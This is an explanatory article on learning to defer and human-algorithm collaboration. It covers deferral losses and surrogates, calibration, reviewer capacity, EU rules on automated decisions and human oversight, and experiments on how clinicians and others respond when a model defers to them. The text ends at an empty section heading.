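# Learning to defer and human-algorithm collaboration: designing for how people respond to recommendations

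## Who decides, and what the algorithm controls

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a predictive model together with a rule that decides which cases the model settles and which go to a person. It is part of the wider study of human-algorithm collaboration, which also covers systems that never settle a case, such as risk scores that a judge reads before deciding on bail, diagnostic aids in clinics, assessments of job applicants, and reminders from a welfare office. Computer scientists, economists and operations researchers work on these systems and borrow heavily from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened under a different choice. Much of the field starts from the complaint that developers tend to build and test these systems as predictors, judging them by how often the output is correct rather than by the decisions people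 make after seeing it.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the algorithm decides. For example, a customer applies for credit on a bank's website, and software approves or refuses the application without any employee looking at it. Whoever designs the software controls the decision itself.

In deferral, an algorithm decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. In a radiology department, for example, software clears the chest X-rays that look plainly normal and sends the others to a radiologist. The designer controls which scans the radiologist sees and what happens to the rest, but not what the radiologist concludes. Designers can learn how to split the cases from data by minimising a deferral loss, which counts the software's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on.

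When an algorithm only advises, a person decides every case. For example, a judge reads a risk assessment and then decides whether to release the defendant. The designer controls only what the judge sees. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model this arrangement and allow the algorithm to make no recommendation in some cases, so that the decision-maker has to reach a view without one.

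A nudge goes to the person who must act. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) uses reminders to renew food benefits as a leading example. In the United States, households on SNAP, the federal food-benefit programme, have to renew their eligibility, and many that still qualify lose their benefits because of paperwork. The agency chooses who gets a reminder but cannot make anyone act on it.

In both advice and nudging, the designer sets only the recommendation, and Zhou uses one model for both. But a judge sees hundreds of recommendations from the same system about other people and can learn its patterns, while a household gets a letter or two about its own food benefits. An agency can also send reminders to households at random and compare who renews. Algorithmic advice normally follows a fixed formula, so two similar defendants get the same advice and nobody sees how the judge would have responded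 to the opposite recommendation.

### Recommendations, decisions and outcomes

The algorithm uses recorded features of the case, x, to produce a recommendation, R. A person then makes a decision, D, and the outcome is Y. The person may also have private information, U, that the algorithm doesn't have.

| Arrangement | R | D | Y | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides (online credit) | Approve or refuse | Same as R | Profit or loss on the loan | Plays no part |
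| Deferral (X-rays) | Clear the scan, or no recommendation | Clear or follow up | The patient's health | What the radiologist knows of the patient's history |
| Advice (bail) | Release or detain | The judge's order | Whether the defendant returns to court without a new offence | What the judge learns at the hearing |
| Nudge (benefits) | Send a reminder or not | The household renews or doesn't | Whether the household has enough to eat | Changes in its income or address |

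D and R each equal 1 for the action in question (release, hire, renew) and 0 for its absence. In the benefits case, R = 0 means only that no letter is sent, which is not advice against renewing.

Potential outcomes are the results each decision would bring. For a job applicant, Y(1) is what the firm gains if it hires her and Y(0) is what it gains if it does not. Only one of the two happens, which is the basic difficulty of the subject. The treatment effect, τ(x), is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among cases with features x.

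McLaughlin and Spiess give a hiring example. A good worker brings a benefit of 1, a bad one brings nothing, and hiring costs c either way. The payoff from hiring, Y(1), is therefore 1 − c for a good applicant and −c for a bad one, while the payoff from not hiring, Y(0), is zero. The treatment effect τ(x) is the chance that an applicant with features x is good, minus c. If c is 0.6 and 70% of applicants with a certain record turn out well, hiring one gains 0.1 on average, so an algorithm acting alone should hire. If only 50% turn out well, it should not. The automation benchmark is the rule of acting whenever τ(x) is at least zero, which is the best rule available if the algorithm's choices take effect directly. Standard methods are designed to find this rule, and many firms and agencies then show its output to a person as advice.

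When a person makes the decision after seeing the algorithm's recommendation, the benchmark may be the wrong thing to show. A manager may rightly reject a recommended applicant with an excellent record because she learned in conversation that he wants a different job. She may also reject good applicants because she gets on better with others. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for both kinds of override, which look identical to the designer.

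The same "what if" notation works for the decision. D(1) is what the judge would do on seeing a recommendation to release, and D(0) is what she would do in the same case on seeing a recommendation to detain. If D(1) = 1 and D(0) = 0, she complies, taking whichever action the algorithm recommends in that case. If the two are equal, she ignores it. McLaughlin and Spiess list two other types, people who do the opposite of what the algorithm recommends and people who switch whenever any recommendation appears, but assume that neither occurs. That assumption seems reasonable for a sensible rule but less so for a strange one. For example, if an algorithm comments only on weak applicants, the lack of a recommendation is a favorable sign. The person's active decision, A, is what she decides when the system is in use but makes no recommendation. It may differ from what she would have decided before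 the system was introduced.

Compliance belongs to a single case and nobody can observe it there, because the judge only ever sees one recommendation. What a designer can hope to estimate is an average. Responsiveness, κ(x), is how much a recommendation raises the chance of the action among cases with features x:

κ(x) = P(D = 1 | R = 1, x) − P(D = 1 | R = 0, x).

A judge with 100 similar defendants might release 30 whatever the advice, detain 30 whatever the advice, and comply in the other 40 cases. She would release 70 if the algorithm recommended releasing them all and 30 if it recommended detaining them all, so κ is 0.4. As long as nobody defies the advice, κ is the share of cases in which people comply. This is different from the rate of agreement. A judge who releases 90 of 100 defendants after advice to release them all agrees with the algorithm 90% of the time, but her responsiveness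 is zero if she would have released the same 90 after advice to detain them all.

All of this assumes that the recommendation changes the outcome only by changing the decision. That is usually reasonable for a reminder letter. McLaughlin and Spiess note that the assumption fails when the advice alters how someone carries out a decision, when they do it, or how much effort they put in. For instance, a manager who hires against the advice might supervise the new employee more closely, which would not show up in D.

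### Why accuracy does not settle performance

In 100 cases with a yes-or-no answer, an algorithm alone might get 80 right and a person alone 75. If the algorithm advises and the person decides, the number of correct decisions depends on how she uses the advice, even though the algorithm's accuracy stays at 80%. The pair gets 75 right if she ignores the advice, 80 if she always follows it, and 90 if she overrides half of the algorithm's 20 errors and follows it otherwise.

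To make the ten good overrides, she has to be right in ten cases where the algorithm is wrong. Suppose that on her own she would get 10 of the algorithm's 20 errors right, along with 65 of the 80 cases it gets right, for a total of 75. She and the algorithm then disagree in 25 cases, of which she is right in 10 and the algorithm in 15. To reach 90, she must keep her own answer in the 10 and accept the algorithm's in the 15. If she does the reverse, she gets 65, which is worse than either of them alone. Her accuracy of 75 and the algorithm's of 80 can therefore lead to a joint result anywhere from 65 to 90, depending on how she handles the 25 disagreements.

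With the same accuracy figures, there may also be nothing to gain from combining the two judgments. Another person who is also right in 75 cases might make every mistake the algorithm makes and five more of her own. However well she chooses between her own view and the algorithm's advice, the pair cannot be right in more than 80 cases.

Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together do better than either would alone. The evidence so far suggests this is uncommon. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021) that found 53 articles reporting results for the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the person with the algorithm. The assisted person did best in only 16 of them. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a later meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that combinations on average did worse than the better of the two alone, with the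 losses concentrated in tasks where people make decisions.

This test is demanding, though, because a pair can fail it and still improve on the unaided person, as 80 improves on 75. For a court that will never let software decide bail, the relevant comparison is with the unaided judge. It is more worrying that people in some studies did worse with an algorithm than they would have done without one. Spiess has argued, in Stanford University's *Researchers develop AI approach with human decision-makers in mind*, that the usual question, "Is the AI better than the human?", is misplaced, and that designers should ask where the two complement each other. The example supports him, because accuracy ranges from 65 to 90 depending on how she handles the disagreements, and comparing 75 with 80 gives no information about those.

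### Why a person keeps the final say

People assisted by an algorithm often do worse than the algorithm alone, so in some jobs it may be right to remove them. The best argument for keeping them is their private information. A doctor has examined the patient and a caseworker has met the claimant, and improving the model can't recover facts that nobody recorded. This argument holds only if people use that information well, which needs to be measured.

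Accountability is another reason to have a person decide. A judge gives reasons, signs an order and can face an appeal. Institutions rely on this accountability even when the person's contribution is uncertain. Zhou describes a profiling tool in Austria that gave women and non-citizens lower predictions, and so lower priority for job training. The labour agency stressed that the scores would only inform caseworkers. The data protection authority stopped the tool anyway. A court later overturned that decision, but by then the data no longer existed. How good the agency's defence was depends on something like κ, because caseworkers who nearly always follow the score add little beyond a signature.

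In European Union law, the older provision is *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of an online credit application. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions for explicit consent, for a contract that requires such processing and for decisions authorised by EU or national law. Where the ground is consent or a contract, the organisation must offer at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

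The rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it mostly excludes algorithms that only advise a person. But in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Which legal rule covers a recommendation can therefore depend on how people respond to it.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights campaigners. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in late October 2026 that the Council had agreed its position and that the European Parliament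 had not yet agreed its own. The existing wording stands until the two agree on a text.

The newer provision is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, particularly with systems that make recommendations for people to decide on. So the drafters saw that people might not use their power to override, but the article sets no standard for how often people should use it or how often they should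 be right.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 (text on EUR-Lex), delayed the article until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, public benefits and the courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to technical standards that missed two deadlines.

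For years to come, the designer of a tool for a court, a clinic or a welfare office will mostly choose the recommendation, R, while somebody else makes the decision, D. The designer cannot replace a judge or observe what she is thinking. Retraining her may be possible, but it is slow and often another department's job. It is comparatively easy to change the rule that produces the recommendations, for example by moving a threshold, sending reminders to different households, or withholding recommendations in cases where the system used to give them. The designer can work out the effect of such a change in advance if people keep responding to each recommendation as they do now, though that is sometimes a poor assumption.

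## Building a rule for handing cases to a person

Deferring means making no recommendation, so deciding when to defer is a special case of deciding what to recommend. The earliest deferral rules were based only on the model.

### From rejection to deferral

In work from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that could reject a case instead of answering. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the framework that grew out of this work. Every rejection carries the same penalty, c, and the classifier answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the classifier rejects a case it has a 25% chance of getting wrong, because the expected penalty for answering is 0.25. The rule is the same no matter who handles the case next.

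A deferral rule that ignores the person who receives the cases can make a system worse than one that never defers. Suppose a clinic sees three equally common types of case, and a doctor has time for only one type.

| Case type | Model's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% |

The model alone gets 75% of all cases right. It is least confident on type 2, so a rule based only on confidence sends those cases to the doctor. She is worse at them than the model, so overall accuracy falls to 73.3%. If the clinic compares the model's accuracy with the doctor's on each type and sends her type 3 instead, overall accuracy rises to 81.7%. This is also higher than the 78.3% she would get by handling every case herself.

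More of the doctor's time would only partly fix the confidence rule. If the clinic sets c at her average error rate, 21.7%, the rule hands her types 2 and 3, and the pair gets 80% of cases right. A single average doesn't show that she is very good at type 3 and poor at type 2.

Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018 by including the person's errors in the loss that trains the model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) credits them with showing that a system can be fairer and more accurate if it allows for the expert's strengths and biases. Mozannar and Sontag objected that the 2018 method did not let the model itself adapt to the expert, and that its training loss could lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data.

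### The deferral loss and the best rule

Research on deferral usually assumes that each case has a correct answer, t, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". This differs from the outcome Y, because t stays the same whatever anyone decides. Write h(x) for the model's answer and m for the person's. Let s(x) be 1 if the system sends cases with features x to the person and 0 if it keeps them. The decision D is then h(x) in the cases the system keeps and m in the others. The combined 0-1 loss charges 1 for each wrong decision and nothing for a right one, so its average is the chance that D is wrong:

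L(h, s) = P(s(x) = 0 and h(x) ≠ t) + P(s(x) = 1 and m ≠ t).

To find the best rule, take all the cases with the same features x. If the system keeps them, it does best to give the most probable answer, which is right with probability max P(t = k | x), the largest value over the possible answers k. If it passes them on, the decision is right with probability P(m = t | x). So it should defer when

P(m = t | x) ≥ max P(t = k | x),

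that is, when the person's chance of being right on x is at least the model's. The total loss is an average over x, and the choice at one value of x leaves the loss at every other value unchanged. Making the better choice at each x therefore minimises the whole.

The person's side of this comparison includes her private information, U. The rule cannot use what a doctor learned from talking to a particular patient, but training data can show that doctors do unusually well on a certain kind of case, whatever the reason. Even with a perfect model of t given x, deferring to someone who has information beyond x could still improve decisions.

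The comparison also works when a person's time has a cost. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed fee. In the clinic, sending a type 3 case to the doctor lowers the chance of error from 30% to 10%, so if an error has a cost of 1, deferring is worthwhile at any fee up to 0.2.

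### A loss that a computer can minimise

Engineers usually train a neural network by adjusting its parameters a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the loss. The 0-1 loss, which counts errors, rarely indicates a direction because a tiny adjustment typically changes none of the network's answers. The count stays flat, then jumps when a case crosses a decision boundary. Engineers therefore usually train with a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimise.

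Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. If there are K possible answers, the network produces K + 1 scores, and the softmax function turns these into positive shares, q, that add up to 1. The loss on one training case is

−log q(t) − 1[m = t] · log q(defer),

where 1[m = t] is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The first term is large when the correct answer has a small share. The second is large when "defer" has a small share, but it applies only in cases the person got right. In use, the system defers if "defer" has at least as large a share as every answer.

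To see why this works, average the loss over all cases with features x. Answer k is correct with frequency P(t = k | x), and the term for "defer" applies with frequency p = P(m = t | x). These frequencies add up to 1 + p. The average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the frequencies, which means that

q(k) = P(t = k | x) / (1 + p) and q(defer) = p / (1 + p).

Because the denominators match, picking the largest share compares the model's accuracy with the person's, exactly as the best rule requires. If there are two possible answers in the clinic example, perfect training would produce these shares:

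| Case type | Likelier answer | Other answer | Defer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.026 | 0.474 | Model decides |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.258 | 0.355 | Model decides |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.158 | 0.474 | Doctor decides |

A surrogate loss is consistent if whatever minimises it over all possible functions also gives the best rule for the original loss. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) later showed that the softmax loss belongs to a family of consistent surrogates that can be built from ordinary classification losses.

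Consistency describes perfect training, which real training doesn't reach. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give a bound for a system that chooses among fixed experts. If the loss from any choice is at most 1 and the average surrogate loss is within u of its minimum, the average deferral loss is within 2√u of its own minimum. A surrogate gap of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the average deferral loss is within 0.2 of the best, which in the clinic would not rule out any of the options above. Actual performance may be much better than the guarantee.

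Consistency is also not a reason to prefer the softmax method to a simpler one, in which a designer trains one model to predict t and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compares the two. Mozannar and Sontag accept that the simpler method is consistent, but they object that its first model uses capacity on cases the person would have handled anyway. In their illustration, the expert perfectly classifies the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can draw only a straight boundary. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably fails to separate the classes in either. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

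*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) calls joint training "single-stage" and uses "two-stage" for methods that fix the predictor first and then learn only the deferral rule. The case for joint training is strongest when the model is small. A hospital that buys a large diagnostic model usually can't retrain it, but with a two-stage method it can fit a new deferral rule whenever the supplier updates the model.

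Joint training can also miss the best rule within a limited class of models. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the early surrogate losses, including the softmax one, lack a property called realizable H-consistency. Without it, minimising the loss may fail to find a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, even if the class contains them. Later losses have this property, at least for some kinds of deferral cost.

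### Calibration and underfitting

A clinic may want to know both whether to defer and how likely the doctor is to be right, for instance to decide whether a case is worth her time. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. With the softmax loss, the person's accuracy can be calculated from the share for "defer" as p = q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)). A share of 0.474 correctly gives 0.90. But because training is imperfect and the share isn't constrained to stay below one half, the formula can give impossible probabilities. A share of 0.55, for example, would put the doctor's chance of being right at 122%.

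Verma and Nalisnick fixed this in 2022 by replacing the softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each answer and one for "defer". The "defer" classifier estimates the person's accuracy directly, and its output always lies between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues kept a softmax but made it asymmetric, so it also gives valid probabilities.

Underfitting means that the model fails to learn even the patterns in its own training data. The loss itself is one cause. When the person is right, the correct answer and "defer" compete for the same total share, so the model gets a weaker push towards the correct answer. A penalty for consulting the person can make underfitting worse. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss weights each option by how far its penalty falls below the largest penalty. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, with a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.1 for consulting the person.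 When the person is wrong, deferring has the largest penalty, 1.1. The correct answer then gets a weight of 1.1, but the 99 wrong answers get 0.1 each, or 9.9 in total. The loss remains consistent because these weights cancel out in the final comparison, but during training most of the signal is noise.

Mozannar and Sontag let the designer put less weight on cases the person already gets right, so that training focuses on the cases she gets wrong. The two-stage method that Narasimhan and colleagues used in 2022 trains the classifier in the ordinary way, then fits the deferral rule. This avoids the interference but gives up the chance to specialise the classifier. For a large model that is accurate on most cases, that is probably a good trade-off.

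### The data a deferral rule needs

Training the rule requires the features of each past case, the correct answer and the person's own answer. The correct answer has to come from a source other than the person, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis. If a hospital uses its doctors' diagnoses as the truth, the doctors are right by definition and the rule will defer everything. When she answered, the person should also have had any information she usually has that the algorithm lacks. Radiologists who reread archived scans without the patients' notes may look less accurate than they are at work.

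Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. With 100 type 2 cases, the standard error on the difference between the model's 60% and the doctor's 55% is about 7 points if their errors are independent, so the clinic could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

The problem is harder when a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose a judge hears 100 similar bail cases, releases 70 defendants and detains 30. She was right about the 60 released defendants who return to court without a new offence and wrong about the other 10, but nobody knows what the 30 detained defendants would have done. Her accuracy could be anything from 60% to 90%. An analyst who drops the detained defendants from the data will estimate it at 86%. He also can't safely infer the missing outcomes from released defendants with the same x, because the judge may have detained the others for something she learned at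 the hearing that x doesn't include.

Some fields don't have this problem. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) used records of urinary tract infections. Laboratories had tested the bacteria against several antibiotics, including ones the doctor had not prescribed, so the researchers knew whether each drug would have worked. Doctors have to choose a drug without these results, which take days, but the researchers could use them to compare doctors with a model on every case and to learn a rule that left to doctors the situations they typically handle well.

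A deferral rule can itself cause missing data. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers queries or passes them to experts, where the system learns the correct answer only for queries that an expert has reviewed. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some level of confidence. There is an 8% chance that it gets the first five reviewed queries right. A system that relies on this record alone will stop deferring such queries, so it will receive no more labels that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues have the system act on a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises towards the true figure as reviews accumulate. This leads to some unnecessary reviews early on.

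### Several experts, and experts who change

When there are several experts, each gets its own "defer" class, and the best rule picks the option with the lowest expected loss, counting both errors and fees. The usual training methods need every expert's answer on every case, which is expensive if the experts are doctors. They also assume that the same experts will be available later.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, drop both requirements. Their system learns as it handles cases, while the set of available experts changes, and it finds out only whether the option it chose was correct. To learn about the others, it sometimes picks an available option at random, which would be hard to justify to a patient whose scan went to a weaker radiologist as a result. Under technical assumptions, the gap between its average loss per case and that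 of the best fixed rule is guaranteed to shrink at a rate of one over the cube root of the number of cases. Making the guaranteed gap ten times smaller therefore takes about a thousand times as many cases, or about a hundred times as many under a further condition.

The same expert's accuracy can also change over time. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A time-dependent rule compares the model's accuracy with the expert's at that moment. Mou and colleagues estimate the expert's accuracy with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next and uses whether the expert's last checked answer was right. In their tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, the system beat standard deferral. The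 experts were simulations, some of which followed the declining accuracy of real annotators. The tests therefore show that the method can track a decline, but not how a tired radiologist would react to the system.

Montreuil and colleagues extend the rule to also choose what information to give the expert. Suppose expert A errs in 20% of cases and expert B in 25%, but a laboratory report would cut B's errors to 10%. If obtaining the report counts as much as 2 percentage points of error, the best choice is B with the report, for a total of 12%. The system has to choose the expert and the report together, because a report that helps B may not help A.

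Training the choice of expert and the choice of advice together is easy to get wrong. One natural training loss multiplies a term for each choice. Montreuil and colleagues give an example in which expert 1 has an expected loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The best option is expert 1 without advice. Yet one version of the product loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two expected losses, which gives 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. The lower score wins, so expert 2 is picked because expert 1 does badly with advice, an option nobody would use. Their replacement estimates how often each combination errs when a chosen reference expert is right and when that expert is wrong, then averages the two. The theory treats each expert as a fixed function of the case and the advice, which suits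 a software tool better than a doctor who may distrust the advice.

### Limited capacity

In the clinic example, the doctor had time for one type of case, but real capacity varies from hour to hour. In 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer (Lykouris and Weng, 2024, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*). Platforms typically remove a post automatically if its predicted harm is above one threshold, keep it if it is below a lower one, and send everything in between to a reviewer.

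Lykouris and Weng find two faults with using fixed thresholds to send borderline posts to reviewers. First, borderline posts aren't always the ones most worth reviewing. If posts of one type are all nearly harmless, a reviewer adds little even when their average harm is right on the border. Another type may look clearly harmful on average but include many innocent posts, such as people quoting abuse to complain about it, and a reviewer can prevent more mistakes there. Second, fixed thresholds don't adjust to the length of the queue. When posts flood in, reviews arrive too late to matter, and in quiet periods reviewers sit idle while the software makes errors they could have caught.

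The alternative system first calculates the expected loss, over the time people will be viewing a post, from leaving the decision to the software. It sends the post to a reviewer if a weighted version of this loss exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. While the software is still learning, the system also sends reviewers the posts whose labels would most improve later decisions, with at most one of these waiting at a time.

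Saketos and colleagues derive a deferral threshold that falls as the backlog grows. Let e be the penalty for a wrong answer and M the full penalty for one more deferral, including the delay it causes to later queries. An answer with a chance a of being right has an expected penalty of e(1 − a), so the system should defer when a < 1 − M/e. If e is 10 and M is 2 when the queue is short, the system defers answers that are less than 80% likely to be right. If a long queue raises M to 5, the threshold drops to 50%, and the model handles some cases it would have deferred when the queue was short. In their test on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts cleared each query before the next arrived, but it made a large difference when they couldn't keep up.

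Both papers assume that reviewers are always right. This makes the queueing problem tractable, but it leaves out the comparison between person and model, which was the reason for sending type 3 rather than type 2 to the doctor. A usable rule for a clinic would need to account for both the queue and this comparison, as well as the possibility that a doctor with a long queue makes more mistakes.

### When the model overtakes the expert

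Deferral helps only at values of x where the person is more accurate than the model. If the clinic's model improves from 70% to 92% on type 3, the doctor is no longer more accurate than the model on any type, so the best rule sends her no cases.

Medical diagnosis may be heading that way. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work through a case like a panel of doctors. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. The figures were 80% and 47% on more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases.

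Despite these averages, the best rule might sometimes defer, since physicians might still be better on some recognisable kind of case. But MAI-DxO missed 17% of the hard cases, so deferring to the physicians could add at most 17 percentage points, and only if they were right on every miss and the system could identify those cases in advance. Physicians scored 36% overall, so the real gain would probably be far smaller.

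The comparison leaves out two of the better reasons to defer. In the test described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the physician and the AI both start from a short summary and ask for details, and a language model with the full case file releases a finding only on request. Neither sees the patient, so the physician has no private information from an examination. The physicians also worked alone, whereas a hospital would pass a baffling case to a specialist or a team. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones. If the study also establishes the correct diagnoses, it will produce the kind of data needed to fit a deferral rule.

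Such a rule will soon be out of date if models keep improving at this pace. On the 2025 version of the test, Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 49.3% of cases right and o3, which OpenAI released less than a year later, got 78.6%. A rule fitted to GPT-4o would have sent physicians many cases that o3 handled better.

A clinic may still have to send some cases to a doctor for legal reasons or accountability. It should then choose the cases where involving her lowers accuracy least, and the model's confidence is an even worse guide to which cases those are. Suppose the model reaches 97%, 85% and 92% on the three types while the doctor stays at 90%, 55% and 90%. Sending her the type 3 cases lowers overall accuracy by less than 1 point, while sending her the type 2 cases, where the model is least confident, lowers it by 10 points.

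### The assumption about human accuracy

The standard theory assumes that a person's accuracy on cases with features x does not depend on the deferral rule. In Mozannar and Sontag's model, the person's answer is a random draw that depends only on the features and the correct answer. This lets the designer decide whether to defer for each x separately, because sending the person more cases of one type cannot change their accuracy on another.

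In the clinic, the doctor's 90% accuracy on type 3 was measured when she saw all three types. Under the new rule she sees only type 3, the type the software hands off. The forecast of 81.7% overall accuracy holds if she stays at 90%. If she drops to 70%, deferral gains nothing over the model alone, and if she drops to 65%, overall accuracy falls to 73.3%, the same as when the software defers the wrong type.

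Recent work partly relaxes the assumption. Mou and colleagues let accuracy vary over time, but the deferral rule does not affect how it varies. They also describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues in which an expert's accuracy depends on how much work she has already done, so a rule that sends her more cases can tire her. Neither approach covers a doctor who reads a scan differently because she knows the software passed it on, though experiments have found that deferral can change how accurately people judge the cases they receive.

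## How people handle the cases they are given

A deferral rule changes the work of the person who receives the cases. She may know that software passed them on, and she no longer sees the ordinary mix. Standard theory leaves out both changes. In the clinic example, if the doctor's accuracy on type 3 fell from 90% to 80% once she saw only those cases, the pair would do no better than she does by handling every case herself, so there would be no complementarity. If it fell to 70%, there would be no reason to defer.

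### Knowing that the model deferred

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 people to sort 20 distorted photographs each into 16 classes, such as bear and airplane. One group received images that a model had delegated because it predicted people would do better on them. The researchers told this group about the delegation, and it got 84.5% right. A second group received delegated images without being told and got 83.7% right. A third received images drawn at random and got 67.1% right.

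The first two groups differed only in what they knew, which made almost no difference. But if the groups were of similar size, about 65 people each, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points. The much larger gap between these groups and the third is weak evidence about behaviour, because the model had picked images for the first two that people tend to recognise. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gap to self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do the task, which was higher in both delegation groups. But people who can recognise the images have good reason to believe they can do the task. A cleaner test would compare the groups only on images the model would have delegated. Going by the reported accuracies, those were about 17% of all images, or three or four of the 20 that each person in the random group saw.

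An earlier experiment did find an effect of 3 or 4 points. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. The participants did not know that a model had deferred all 80 photographs. A quarter of the images came with no message, a quarter with a notice that the model had deferred, a quarter with the model's prediction, and a quarter with both. People got 58.4% right with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people expect a hard image and concentrate.

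Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy. On images the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On images it got right, most people already agreed with it, so showing the prediction could improve their accuracy less. This is a good argument for hiding the model's prediction when it defers.

The benefit of the notice may be harder to reproduce. Each participant saw some images with it and some without, so they may have used it to decide where to spend their effort. Someone who receives only deferred cases gets no such signal. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to carry over to other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

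A deferral notice had a worse effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause can be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these, and each needs a different treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A random half saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the others, the system replaced its wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with the words "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions where the system would withhold its prediction.

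| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

A simulation built on old records would have assumed that clinicians perform as in the first column when a prediction is withheld. Their rate of unneeded treatments did return to that level, but they missed more needed treatments. That increase was statistically significant, while the shortfall in overall accuracy (55% against 62%) was not. In respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may well be more harmful than giving an unneeded one.

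Before they could continue, clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present, but some may still have read it as "no". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with a visible prediction came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may therefore help, although the experienced group also included more physicians and older people. The cases without AI always came first, so the order could explain part of the change, but it would not obviously explain why missed treatments rose and unneeded ones did not. The active decision, A, seems to have differed from the unaided decision, even though clinicians had no prediction for the condition in either situation.

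### When one kind of case fills the queue

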